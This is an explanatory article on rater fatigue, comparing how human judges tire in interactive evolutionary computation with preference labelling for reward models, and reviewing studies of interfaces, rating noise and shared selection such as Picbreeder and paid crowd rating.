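# Rater fatigue in preference labelling, and whether sharing the work among several people repairs it as it did in interactive evolution

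## How do people select outputs in interactive evolution and in reward-model training?

Rater fatigue is a change in how a person judges, or in their willingness to keep judging, caused by the judging they have already done. It can affect any computer system that relies on a long series of human choices, including interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) and reward-model training. In IEC, a program breeds designs, such as pictures or melodies, and a person picks which ones to breed from. In reward-model training, which is newer and much larger in scale, people compare the outputs of an AI system, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to train the AI system further. IEC researchers encountered user fatigue early, and one of their remedies was to share the choosing among several people. Whether that would also help the people who label AI outputs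 depends a good deal on how similar the two procedures are.

### One generation of interactive evolution

Ordinary evolutionary computation starts from a population of candidate solutions, each with a numerical code called its chromosome. A fitness function, a formula for scoring candidates, determines which of them become parents. The program mixes and alters the parents' codes to make the next population, then repeats the process. *Conflict Resolution and a Framework for Collaborative Interactive Evolution* (Szumlanski, Wu and Hughes, 2006) prints this procedure next to the interactive version, which differs only in the line where a human, instead of the formula, scores the offspring. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, defines the field the same way. Using a human makes sense when nobody can write the formula but a person can judge the results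 by looking or listening. Takagi's examples include computer graphics, music, industrial design and the fitting of hearing aids.

In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2013), a person rates each of nine images from one to five, and the program then breeds nine more, for ten generations in all.

Suppose, for simplicity, that four numbers determine each image and that the user only has to mark favourites. The user likes the outline of one image, coded (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1), and the colours of another, coded (0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8), so these two become the parents. Crossover builds a child by taking each number at random from one parent or the other, which might give (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8). Mutation then adds a little random noise, which might change the code to (0.3, 0.25, 0.42, 0.7). The resulting image resembles both parents. In each generation,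 the program makes nine new images this way, shows them to the user and waits for the next selection.

*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shows the user 20 images at a time, each produced by an image generator from a list of 20 numbers. The images the user selects carry over to the next round, though mutation may alter them. Crosses between randomly chosen pairs of the selected images fill most of the remaining places. Two places go to new random images, so that the user keeps seeing features that the selected images lack. A slider lets the user set how strong the mutations are. The process continues until the user decides to stop.

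The panels are always small. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives a three-by-four grid as typical, and *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website that shows 15 images. Takagi explains that a screen can hold only so many pictures, and that sounds are harder to compare because the user has to hear them one after another and remember them. There are also few generations, usually ten or twenty at most.

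Users can either select the candidates they like, which Takagi calls simulated breeding, or rate every candidate on a scale. Bontrager and colleagues point out that selection alone does not show which of the chosen images the user liked best, so ratings give the program more information. But Takagi also notes that users rate candidates relative to others in the same generation. A four in the second generation may not mean the same as a four in the ninth, since the images may have improved in between.

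### From a preference label to a trained model

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, then optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

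Collecting preference data starts with a prompt. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert uses a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots answered with rather similar poems. There is no answer key, so a rater reads both and decides which is better, and the record of that decision is a preference label. The label only records which answer the rater preferred, so the winning poem need not be good, and on a factual question both answers might be right or both wrong.

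Some interfaces ask raters to compare two answers on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points, which rules out ties. Most teams then discard the degree of preference and record only which answer the rater chose and which they rejected. Raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, instead ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Ranking nine answers is quite close to what the IEC user does with nine images. Midjourney, an image generator, is closer still, because it shows its users several pictures per request and, according to Lambert, feeds their selections back into training.

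Professional workers, often hired through specialist vendors and given long written instructions, do much of this labelling for the most popular language models. Since about the time of GPT-4, language models have also judged outputs, far more cheaply. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although the mix of human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

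A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output one number, a score, for a given prompt and answer. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats each item as having a hidden strength, and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is the exponential of its score r, this becomes

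P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores 1.10 higher than answer B, the model predicts that a rater will choose A 75% of the time, because the exponential of −1.10 is about 0.333 and 1 divided by 1.333 is 0.75. A is then three times as strong as B, which gives odds of three to one. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.20 gives about 90%. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap. A reward score therefore means little on its own, as does an IEC user's rating of four out of five.

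Training reverses this process by starting with known labels and fitting the scores to them. For each label, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the 1.10 gap, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater picks A and 1.39 if the rater picks B. The program adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. The standard calculation has no term for who made the choice or how many pairs that person had already judged that day, so labels from the start and end of a shift count equally.

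In the final step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting version, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). No rater needs to look at these answers because the reward model stands in for the raters, much as a surrogate model can stand in for a user in IEC.

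### Where the two procedures part ways

An IEC user's choice determines what appears next on the screen. If the user picks the two images above, the next nine descend from them, and a different pair would send the search in another direction. Each judgement therefore depends on the one before.

In preference labelling, by contrast, a rater's choice in the fiftieth pair normally has no bearing on the fifty-first. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth around $500,000, in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that production systems usually go through the pipeline more than once, and Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. This repetition creates a feedback loop, but each cycle takes weeks and responds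 to the labels of a whole workforce, so no single rater steers it.

Developers usually collect preference labels in batches, but not always. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline training, which uses an existing preference dataset, from online training, in which developers keep collecting labels as the model changes. The original 2017 version of the method was also adaptive. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), it kept several reward models and sent people the comparisons on which those models disagreed most. When raters judge every reply in a long conversation, the conversation usually continues from the answer they chose, so each choice affects what they see next, as in interactive evolution.

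The other large difference is whose taste counts. IEC usually serves the person making the selections, so if that person starts to prefer stranger pictures, those become the right ones. A reward model has to serve many people, most of whom never labelled anything. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that its single score mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the rater's psychology and culture and the influence of the interface.

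Raters also have written instructions, so a label can be wrong even if it matches the rater's own preference. Lambert considers it an open question whether paid raters follow the instructions or their own values. Either way, a rater who changes their mind halfway through leaves a dataset whose first half disagrees with its second, and the reward model must fit both. When an IEC user does the same, the search moves in a new direction.

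### Four meanings of fatigue

IEC papers use "fatigue" to mean at least four different problems, which do different kinds of damage. Lehman and Miikkulainen, for instance, write of users becoming tired or bored, which may not be the same thing.

The simplest effect of fatigue is that a person stops early, which doesn't make the judgements already made any worse. In interactive evolution, this can end a run before anything good has appeared, while in preference labelling it means fewer labels or another rater taking over.

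The rest concern people who keep rating. For example, a rater might judge the same forty pairs at the start and end of a day and change ten of the answers.

If the ten changes show no pattern, and a third showing would produce a different set, the rater is making more random errors. These errors tend to cancel out over many labels because they have no consistent direction.

If most of the changes instead go towards the longer answer, or towards the one on the left, the rater has started to rely on a shortcut, a cue that is easier to check than the quality of the text. Shortcuts are more worrying than random slips because many raters may use the same one. They may therefore create a shared bias, a mistake that many people make in the same direction, which hiring more raters does not cancel. Lambert names length and formatting among the known biases in preference data. These biases alone don't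 show that anyone was tired, since a fresh rater may like long answers too.

The last possibility is that the rater's standard has drifted. After reading a hundred evasive answers, the rater penalises evasiveness more than they did in the morning. The new judgements are careful, and the rater would repeat them on a third showing, but they follow a different rule.

Takagi describes the IEC user as having a target in mind and judging each candidate by how far it seems to be from that target. The target can change, which is drift, and the user's estimates of distance can vary, which is random error. Takagi regards both kinds of variation as unavoidable in human judgement, so neither alone is proof of fatigue. A change counts as fatigue only if earlier judging caused it, and showing that requires a comparison with people who have judged less.

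### Rotation and pooling

"Sharing the work" also covers more than one arrangement. Rotation means replacing one judge with another after each turn, so that nobody judges for long. A turn is one person's unbroken stretch of judging. Pooling combines many people's judgements into one dataset or one vote, however long each person has been judging. "Rotation" is this reference's own word and is not a standard term in IEC. The field calls sharing in general "collaborative interactive evolution", which covers both arrangements and some others.

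Several people can share the work by pooling their votes or by rotating, and either method can be used without the other. If five people view the same nine-image screen for twenty generations, and the program breeds from the images with the most votes, each person looks at 180 images, as many as a lone user would. Pooling may cancel some individual slips, but it gives nobody a rest. If the five instead work one after another for four generations each, each person looks at only 36 images, but each generation depends on one person's judgement.

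Actual systems mix pooling and rotation. Szumlanski and colleagues had each member of a group design a cartoon character, then used a program to evolve new characters from the combined designs. This is pooling, with users' input gathered once at the start. On Picbreeder, Secretan and colleagues' website, a user can open an image someone else has published and continue breeding from it. This is close to rotation, except that people stop when they like and the original image stays available for others to take in a different direction. The Living Image Project, which Secretan and colleagues also describe, waited for 300 votes before breeding each new generation and allowed each person at most 25 votes a day, so it pooled votes and also limited each person's turn. Lehman and Miikkulainen combined both methods. Each paid task covered one generation of nine images, and five workers rated every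 generation. Across all their experiments, 726 people completed 2,300 tasks, an average of just over three each.

A reward model's dataset normally pools the choices of many raters, but pooling doesn't determine how long each rater works before handing over to another. The same hundred raters could produce a dataset of the same size by each labelling for eight hours without a break or by rotating every half hour.

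## What does fatigue do to a person steering interactive evolution?

The best-documented effect of fatigue in interactive evolution is that people stop. In a 2001 survey, Takagi calls fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem and blames it for the usual limit of ten or twenty generations, whereas ordinary evolutionary computation often runs for hundreds. A user who rates 20 designs per generation makes 400 judgements in twenty generations. The limit is a rule of thumb for how long people carry on, and it doesn't measure whether their judgements get worse over time.

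Many tasks need only a few rounds, so the limit matters less than it might. In one project that Takagi describes, children bred controllers for Lego robots by choosing the ones that moved most interestingly. With nine robots per generation, they got good movement within five to seven generations. Even so, Takagi thought interactive evolution would not become practical until researchers dealt with fatigue. Takagi (2018), in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, still described fatigue as a serious problem, especially when the users are members of the public.

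Takagi reports that comparing sounds or films from memory adds to the fatigue and lengthens the session. People also have to compare large or detailed pictures from memory if they don't all fit on one screen, so enlarging the population to speed up the search can cause the same problem. GenJam, a program that evolves jazz solos, saves some time by collecting ratings while the melody plays.

### Why old and new ratings do not match

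A user may give a design three out of five, then give it two after the program copies it unchanged into the next generation. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, uses this example to show that a design's rating depends on the other designs in its generation, which have probably improved.

Some experiments build this into the instructions. Todoroki and Takagi (2000), in *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, told listeners in most of their tests to give the lowest mark to the worst sound in each generation and the highest to the best. There is a good reason to do so. On a fixed scale, as Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, explain, early designs would score low and late ones high, which would leave the program with little basis for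 choosing among designs of the same generation. (The journal put this survey online in 2018 but did not assign it to an issue until March 2024, so some catalogues list it as a 2024 paper.)

Relative ratings work well for choosing parents but badly for anything that compares generations, such as training a surrogate model on all of a user's past ratings. Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, proposed a simple correction that uses designs carried over from one generation to the next. Say three such designs were rated 3, 4 and 5 at first and 2, 2 and 4 in the next generation. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.33, so the program adds 1.33 to every rating in the newer generation. A new design rated 4 then counts as 5.33 on the older scale.

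In simulations on two standard test functions, surrogate models trained on the corrected ratings sped up the search more than models trained on the raw ones. The correction is rough, and Takagi acknowledges that its errors build up over the generations. It also assumes that ratings of an old design fall because the new designs are better. If the user has instead become harsher after an hour of judging, the correction will mistake that for an improvement in the designs.

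Fatigue is hard to detect in an ordinary session log. A falling rating for an unchanged design could come from better competing designs, a shift in taste or carelessness, and the log alone doesn't show which.

### Making each judgement easier

Much of the research on fatigue has focused on the interface, including the idea of using fewer rating levels. Takagi argues that nobody can really tell a 62 from a 63 on a 100-point scale and that deciding between them is tiring, so a scale of five or seven levels should be less work.

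Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, compared three ways of rating faces in a program that evolves drawings of them. Eighteen people tried rating all the faces at once with a 196-level slider, one face at a time with the same slider, and one face at a time with five levels. They used each version for three generations in a row, then said how easy it was to judge the faces and enter the ratings. When faces appeared one at a time, people found five levels easier than 196, and the difference was significant at the 1% level. There was no significant difference between the five-level version and the one that showed all the faces together.

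A second test, with ten people, complicates the explanation. Users gave each face a rough mark out of five, the program sorted the faces by mark, and users then adjusted the marks on the detailed scale. They found this easier than giving the rough marks alone, even though it added a second pass. Fine distinctions are perhaps easier to make when similar faces are next to each other.

Coarse ratings also discard information, which could slow the search. Takagi and colleagues ran simulations with three to 15 rating levels and compared them with a continuous scale. The results hardly differed over the first 20 generations. According to Takagi's survey, the loss becomes significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most users would have stopped.

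According to the survey, coarse ratings significantly reduce fatigue. That is a generous reading of this experiment, in which participants were asked about ease of use after three generations. A scale that is easy to use for three generations may well be less tiring over 20, but the experiment didn't run that long.

In another test, aimed at boredom, Todoroki and Takagi had 18 listeners evolve filters to restore distorted recordings of Japanese speech, over five generations of 20 filters each. One version used the same sentence for every filter throughout, another used a different sentence for each of the 20 filters, and a third used a single new sentence in each generation. Each listener tried every pair of versions in both orders, over three days with breaks.

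Listeners rated the version that changed sentences between generations as easier and less tiring than either of the others, again at the 1% level. Changing the sentence for every filter didn't help, presumably because it is hard to compare two filters processing different words. Listeners also judged the best speech they ended up with in that version to be worse than in the single-sentence one. Changing the sentence between generations made the task more comfortable but didn't significantly improve the final speech. Many of the listeners said they would have got bored anyway.

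Todoroki and Takagi then tried to make judging from memory easier. They believed that after many rounds users "lose a basis for their evaluation" and start rating on an imprecise scale, so they marked the previous generation's best sound and let users replay it as a reference. Of the 12 people who expressed a preference, 11 found this version easier and less tiring. Nine of 11 also thought it reached good results faster, but this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

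Todoroki and Takagi also tried presenting the sounds one at a time, playing the next one as soon as the user entered a rating. Nine of the ten people whose answers counted found this easier than seeing all 20 play buttons at once, and it was measurably quicker. Some said the full display had felt oppressive. But Todoroki and Takagi warn that the ratings may be less reliable, because users have less opportunity to go back and adjust their first impressions. This complicates measuring fatigue by asking people how they feel, since some of the comfort may come from judging less carefully.

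Paired comparison is the interface closest to preference labelling. The user sees two designs at a time, rather than rating all 20, and picks the better one, which goes on to the next round of a knockout tournament. Takagi notes that finding a winner among n designs takes n − 1 comparisons, so 20 designs need 19. Comparing every pair would take 190.

A knockout identifies the winner but ranks the other designs poorly. If the two best of eight designs meet in the first round, the second-best goes out immediately and ties with the worst. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues summarise a test by Watanabe and colleagues in which people fitted hearing aids either by paired comparison or in the usual way. Both methods took about the same number of generations. As in the other tests, the gain was in how the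 work felt to users, who were more positive about the pairs and found them easier to compare.

### How much inconsistency can the search absorb?

If tired users make more random errors, the damage depends on how well the search tolerates them. Takagi's survey reports that evolutionary search is robust to noise, and that simulations based on measured fluctuations in human ratings found little effect. In a Japanese version of the survey, Takagi says this is mainly because the search doesn't have to land on an exact point. Designs that the user cannot tell apart are equally good, and a carmaker looking for next year's model would be happy with any of several cars with the right character. The argument is weaker for a witness trying to reconstruct one particular face.

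The 1996 paper includes such a measurement. The paper is probably an early account of the work behind the survey's claim, since the survey cites a later article by the same three researchers. One person rated 60 faces five times each, in shuffled order. Takagi and colleagues used the spread of each face's five ratings to estimate how much a person's ratings fluctuate, then added random errors of that size to their simulation. Coarse and continuous scales again performed almost identically over 20 generations. Because the errors were present with both scales, the comparison does not show how much better a perfectly consistent user would have done.

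Quiroz and colleagues made that comparison with a simulated user. Each design is a string of 100 ones and zeros, and strings with more ones are better. Random strings average 50 ones. The program keeps a population of 100 strings and shows nine of them to the simulated user, who picks whichever has the most ones. The program then scores all 100 by how closely they match the pick, and breeds from the high scorers. It can take a new pick every generation or less often, reusing the last pick in between. Each run ended after 20 picks, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

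To make the user inconsistent, they added a random error to each string's count of ones before the user chose. Sigma, the standard deviation of this error, gives its typical size. The table shows the average score of the best string at the end, for two ways of choosing which nine strings to show.

| Size of error (sigma) | Best nine shown, pick every generation | Best nine shown, pick every fifth generation | Varied nine shown, pick every fifth generation |
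|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

In the middle column, a sigma of 1 removes about a fifth of the improvement over 50, a sigma of 2 about a third, and a sigma of 5 about three fifths. These fractions understate the damage, because 50 is only the average number of ones in a random string, and the best of 100 random strings would typically have about 62. A final score of 60.4 is therefore no better than a lucky draw from the starting population, and the 20 picks have achieved very little.

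If one string has three more ones than another, a user with a sigma of 1 prefers the worse string about 2% of the time. This rises to 14% with a sigma of 2 and 34% with a sigma of 5, compared with 50% for random guessing. Mistakes are also more common when the strings are similar. If they differ by a single one, even the user with a sigma of 1 is wrong about 24% of the time. The strings in a population become more alike as a search proceeds, so a user can make more mistakes later on even if they are as consistent as they were at the start.

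Similarity also helps explain why the varied display holds up better. Quiroz and colleagues point out that if the user mistakenly picks the third-best string and the program then shows nine similar strings, the user has little chance to recover on the next screen. With a varied screen, the user can correct the mistake.

Takagi's optimism is compatible with these results as long as the errors are small. When the user picked every generation, a sigma of 1 lowered the score by only about two points if the program showed the best strings. If it showed nine random strings instead, the score did not fall (65.9 without errors and 66.2 with them). A sigma of 5 ruined the search under every display that Quiroz and colleagues tried. Pei and Takagi are more cautious than the 2001 survey. They say that some algorithms are sensitive to noise and need a filter to remove it.

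The harm from a mistake also depends on how much each judgement affects the search. Users in the face experiment rated every design, so a slip affected one rating among many, whereas a single pick in the string experiment determines the score of the whole population. Asking the user only every fifth generation makes each pick affect the search for longer. This raises the score from 70.0 to 76.3 if the user is accurate, but gives no advantage at a sigma of 5. An interface that asks for fewer judgements may therefore need more accurate ones.

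Nobody yet knows which value of sigma in this table matches a tired person. Quiroz and colleagues chose the values themselves and kept each one constant throughout a run, while a tiring user's errors would presumably grow. They also modelled only random error, whereas a user who starts to favour whatever is in the top-left corner would pull the search consistently in the wrong direction. And a user who loses interest in blue and starts choosing yellow, an example they give, may be exploring sensibly.

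### What the experiments measured instead

Several of these studies use a proxy for fatigue. Quiroz and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in user effort because their method matched a conventional one with 20 picks instead of 200 ratings. But the user has to look at nine strings for each pick, or 180 over the run, compared with 200 in the conventional version. If looking and comparing are what tire the user, the reduction in fatigue could be small.

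The studies with real people mostly asked them how easy or tiring the work was. The answers are useful because someone who feels worn out is likely to stop, and this limits interactive evolution in practice. But they are weak evidence about accuracy, since people can feel bored and still judge well, or feel comfortable because they have stopped trying.

Simulated users never get tired, yet in the 2008 paper Takagi recommends them particularly for developing ways to reduce fatigue, arguing that researchers cannot repeat a test on a real person under the same conditions. Pei and Takagi also say that real people's evaluations are not reliable or repeatable enough for comparing algorithms. Simulation is a reasonable way to find out which algorithm needs fewer generations, but it doesn't show whether the people using that algorithm would be less tired. One method covered in Takagi's 2001 survey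 suggests they might not be. It displayed designs in the order the program expected the user to rank them. The method predicted well in simulation, but a test with people found no significant reduction in fatigue.

None of the studies described here tracked whether a real user's choices became less consistent during a session. The 300 face ratings come closest, but they came from only one person. The paper analyses their spread by rating and by generation, without reporting whether the person's fifth pass was more erratic than the first. The generation numbers (1, 10 and 20) refer to when the program produced the faces, not when the person rated them. *User Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2011) states in its abstract that a tired user "probably misleads the algorithm", which is plausible, but the abstract reports no measurements.

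Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by showing users the same nine designs early and late in a session and recording whether they make the same choice. This avoids the problem of ratings that depend on their neighbours. A comparison group would need to see the late screens without having done the earlier work. Researchers could also give users a target. In a study that Takagi's survey describes, people reconstructed a given face and could freeze features they were satisfied with. Each step took 30% longer, but they finished sooner and the faces were significantly closer to the target. Knowing the target, researchers could also check whether errors grew from one generation to the next.

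## How has interactive evolution shared selection among several people, and did it help?

If one person gives up after ten or twenty generations, another can continue the run. In Genetic Images, a museum exhibit that the computer artist Karl Sims described in 1993, visitors chose which pictures would breed by standing in front of several displays, and later visitors could pick up where they left off.

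Later systems divided up the choosing in very different ways, partly because their designers had different goals. Some wanted to spare people work. Others wanted a design that a whole group would accept, and reaching agreement can still tire everyone involved.

### Continuing where someone else stopped

Secretan and colleagues took the same idea online with Picbreeder. The server stores each generation of a session, but other people see only the image the user published. When someone continues from that image, which the site calls branching, the program breeds a new screen of images from the published image's code.

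The code is a small network of mathematical functions, which the program occasionally enlarges by adding functions and connections. A newcomer therefore inherits the structure that earlier users built. Secretan and colleagues illustrate this with two landscapes. The first took 40 generations to evolve from a random image. The second took 14, starting from an existing landscape and reusing its shoreline and skyline.

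Between August 2007 and August 2010, the site received more than 85,000 visits, and slightly over 500 people registered. Users made more than 155,000 selections and published over 7,500 images, 88% of them branched from another image. The median image took 11 generations in the session that produced it, which is about as long as Takagi would expect one person to last. Counting the generations in its ancestors' sessions too, the median was 135. Branching therefore allowed much longer searches without longer sessions. The average image built on nearly ten earlier sessions, though not always by different people, since many users returned to the same family of images.

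Secretan and colleagues also argue that the longer searches led to images a lone user would probably not have reached. Of the 763 images in the site's top-rated category, 98% took more than 20 generations in total. But long histories were normal on Picbreeder, where top-rated images averaged 154 generations and all published images averaged 151. Among images with at least one rating, the correlation between total generations and average rating was only 0.088, so search length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Secretan and colleagues suggest that people may continue to appreciate early images, as they do the *Mona Lisa*.

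Human selection clearly mattered. When Secretan and colleagues bred images by random selection for a similar range of generations, they got nothing recognisable. However, they didn't test whether selection by many people beats selection by one persistent person.

One Picbreeder user published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the collection, for no pay. The ten most prolific users, about 2% of the total, published over half of the top-rated images, while most visitors only looked. The limits on a single session evidently don't stop enthusiasts from coming back. The site's statistics leave out sessions that people abandoned without publishing anything, which probably include many of the tired or bored users.

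Branching needs fewer judgements per generation than voting does. The Living Image Project, which used voting, collected 8,346 votes in 14 months but completed only 25 generations. On Picbreeder, which uses branching, one person's selection is enough to produce the next generation. Secretan and colleagues add that Living Image's voters had no way to coordinate, which made it hard to steer the images towards anything recognisable.

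### Five raters for every generation

Volunteers will breed pictures for fun, but Lehman and Miikkulainen wanted a method that would also work for tasks nobody enjoys, so they paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, five cents a screen. Averaging the ratings had favoured images that most people found merely acceptable, so the program gave each image offspring in proportion to how many of its five raters scored it highest.

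Of the 620 workers in the experiments on evolving pictures, 419 did a single task, which meant judging nine images, and only 65 did more than four tasks. Most workers therefore never saw the results of their choices, so they missed the creative satisfaction that motivates Picbreeder's volunteers.

One set of ten runs started from random images, and another started from images that a program had selected for rare combinations of features, such as symmetry and brightness. Ten workers then rated the favourites from the first and last generations of each run. In the runs with selected starting images, the final favourites scored significantly higher than the initial ones. They also scored higher than the final favourites from the random starts. Lehman and Miikkulainen don't report a significant gain within the random-start runs, so ten generations of paid selection may not have been enough to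 improve much on random images.

The last experiment was deliberately dull. Workers rated different arrangements of the same four pictures, which started out bunched near the top-left corner. By the tenth generation, the favourite layouts scored significantly higher than those in the first, but the gain was less than one point on the five-point scale. The bad starting position left plenty of room for improvement. Mutation moves the pictures at random, so they might have spread out somewhat even if nobody had been choosing, and Lehman and Miikkulainen did not run a comparison with random selection.

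They present payment as a way around fatigue, but they didn't measure fatigue or have anyone work alone. Having one worker rate all ten screens would have cost 50 cents, compared with $2.50 for the 50 tasks in each shared run. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the short turns improved the result, whether having five opinions did, or whether one worker would have done just as well. Short turns also don't guarantee fresh workers, because someone who did only one of these tasks may have spent the previous three hours on other people's.

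In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Hall and Yaman (2024) also had five people rate every generation, but used the same five throughout. Their program bred codes for an image generator trained on about 81,000 artworks. Over 25 generations of 15 images, each person scored every image from one to ten in an online questionnaire. An image's average score determined its chance of becoming a parent. Each rater therefore scored 375 images, as many as they would have scored alone.

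The average scores kept rising until the end. Thirty-one other people compared ten of the best images from the run with random ones, and preferred the evolved images 60% of the time. When Hall and Yaman replaced the five raters with an automatic aesthetic score, the best images were preferred only 49% of the time. This is good evidence that human judgement helped, but little evidence about sharing, because nobody evolved images alone. The 60% may also slightly overstate the improvement, because the ten best of 375 images would probably beat random ones even if the average had never improved.

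The raters in the study may have grown bored with familiar images. Whenever two images became too similar, the program replaced one with a new random image. It did this 17 times, and in 14 cases the raters scored the new image above that generation's average. Hall and Yaman suggest that the raters liked novelty. If so, the scores partly reflected what the raters had already seen, though the study did not compare their scores with those of people new to the images.

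Hall and Yaman mention that bringing in different people at different times could help with fatigue, but they didn't try it.

### Groups whose members come and go

In *Character Design Generation System Using Multiple Users' Gaze Information*, Takenouchi and Tokumaru (2021) let the membership of a group change during a run. Group members also don't have to rate the designs. According to Fukuoka Institute of Technology's *From voting evaluation to gaze evaluation*, designs compete in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the system decides each winner by where the group members are looking.

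In real use, people might arrive or leave partway through, so Takenouchi and Tokumaru tested two situations. In the first, the number of judges changed from one generation to the next. In the second, different members of a fixed pool judged each generation. They report that the system could still produce satisfying designs in both.

The second situation is effectively rotation. However, it was meant to test whether the designs would remain acceptable as the judges changed, and the abstract reports satisfaction with the designs, not fatigue. The system might reduce effort even for people who stay throughout, since looking is easier than scoring. But gaze measures attention, and people may stare at an outfit because it is odd rather than because they like it.

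Other systems from the same researchers combine gaze or votes from a group. Isoda, Takenouchi and Tokumaru (2018), in *Gaze-Voting Interface for Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, aimed to generate designs from several people's preferences by tracking their eye movements. Fukuoka Institute of Technology also describes systems in which people vote between two designs, and reports that trials with around 100 participants are under way. With that many voters, each person could skip most rounds and every round would still get many votes.

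### Parallel searches that exchange favourites

People can also work at the same time, each running their own search on their own computer. After every generation, the program copies each person's favourite design to the other screens. Each person rates these designs along with their own, and any that score well can become parents, so a new office design may combine one person's yellow chairs with a colleague's blue carpet.

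Miki, Hiroyasu and Tomioka, in *Parallel Distributed Interactive Genetic Algorithm*, tested shared selection on office colour schemes. Sixty people worked in groups of four, choosing colours for the partition, carpet, table, computer and chair to make the office either bright and cheerful or cool and calm. Everyone used both the shared system and an ordinary solo version, without knowing which was which, so this experiment does have a single-user control.

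In the shared version, users received designs that other people had favoured. For comparison, each generation of the solo version included three deliberately mutated designs. On a five-point scale, users gave the incoming designs an average of 3.01 and the mutated ones 2.00. It isn't very surprising that another person's favourite is a better starting point for new designs than a random change. Scores for the incoming designs also varied more, and Miki and colleagues suggest that some came from people with different tastes.

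In most groups, the final designs were more alike than when the same people worked alone. Miki and colleagues considered this a success because it suggested that the system could help a team agree on one design. Miki, Hiroyasu and Tomioka (2005) compared the two systems again in *Validity of the Consensus Building System*, this time also looking at how users rated the final designs, and reached the same conclusion.

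In the office experiment, Miki and colleagues accounted for fatigue only by limiting session length. They stopped each session after ten generations, because users generally manage about 20 and everyone had to try both systems. They did not ask which system was more tiring. There was no obvious reason for the shared one to be less tiring, since each person still had to rate a full screen in every generation.

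Exchanging designs after every generation also makes everyone wait for the slowest person. Miki, Yamamoto and colleagues avoided this in *Global Asynchronous Distributed Interactive Genetic Algorithm* by storing users' favourite designs in a shared pool, so each user could work at any time. Each user saw 12 designs from their own search and four drawn at random from the pool.

In one study, 46 students, 23 men and 23 women from two institutions, designed a three-coloured flag for an imaginary Mediterranean island nation. Each student did five runs of 20 generations. They worked alone in the first run, shared favourites with students of the same sex in the next two, and shared them with everyone in the last two. At the end, students scored their own five flags in order of preference, and the later flags scored higher on average.

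The improvement may not be due to sharing, because the solo run always came first and students had more practice by the later runs. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity could explain the improvement, but they think it more likely that the pool was filling up with better designs. Running the solo version last for half of the students would have helped separate the two explanations.

The students used the pool fairly little and mostly preferred flags they had bred themselves. In the first two shared runs, they chose someone else's flag as the best on the screen 225 times. If each student chose one best flag per generation, that is about 12% of 1,840 choices, although other people's flags made up a quarter of every screen. A few borrowed designs still spread widely. An orange, white and blue flag from the first shared run spread among the men in the second and among the women in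 the third, and a yellow, white and blue version spread through both groups in the final run.

That is convenient if everyone has to agree on a flag, but it would be a disadvantage if the aim were to collect independent opinions. People who see each other's favourites may start to make the same choices for the same reasons, so their mistakes would be less likely to cancel out.

The clearest evidence that exchange between users can improve a result comes from music. In *Parallel distributed Interactive Genetic Algorithm for composing music melody*, ten people evolved melodies, two at a time, and their ratings rose almost continuously. The experiment had no version without exchange, so the rise could have come from ordinary interactive evolution. Fukumoto and Nomura (2018) added that comparison in *Music Melodies Suited to Multiple Users' Feelings*, where ten people composed in pairs, with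 and without exchanging melodies. With the exchange, ratings in the final generation were higher and the melodies were more similar.

Fukumoto and Nomura wanted melodies that would suit several people at once, so both results support the method. But five pairs is a small sample, and the composers themselves gave the ratings. A rating can also depend on the other options presented, as Takagi found with designs carried over between generations. Fukumoto and Nomura's abstract does not mention fatigue.

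Quiroz and colleagues studied the same kind of exchange with simulated users, whose goal was again to breed strings with as many ones as possible. They gave a user between one and nine peers, each running a separate search, and let the user pick from the peers' strings as well as their own. Results improved as the number of peers grew, but only moderately.

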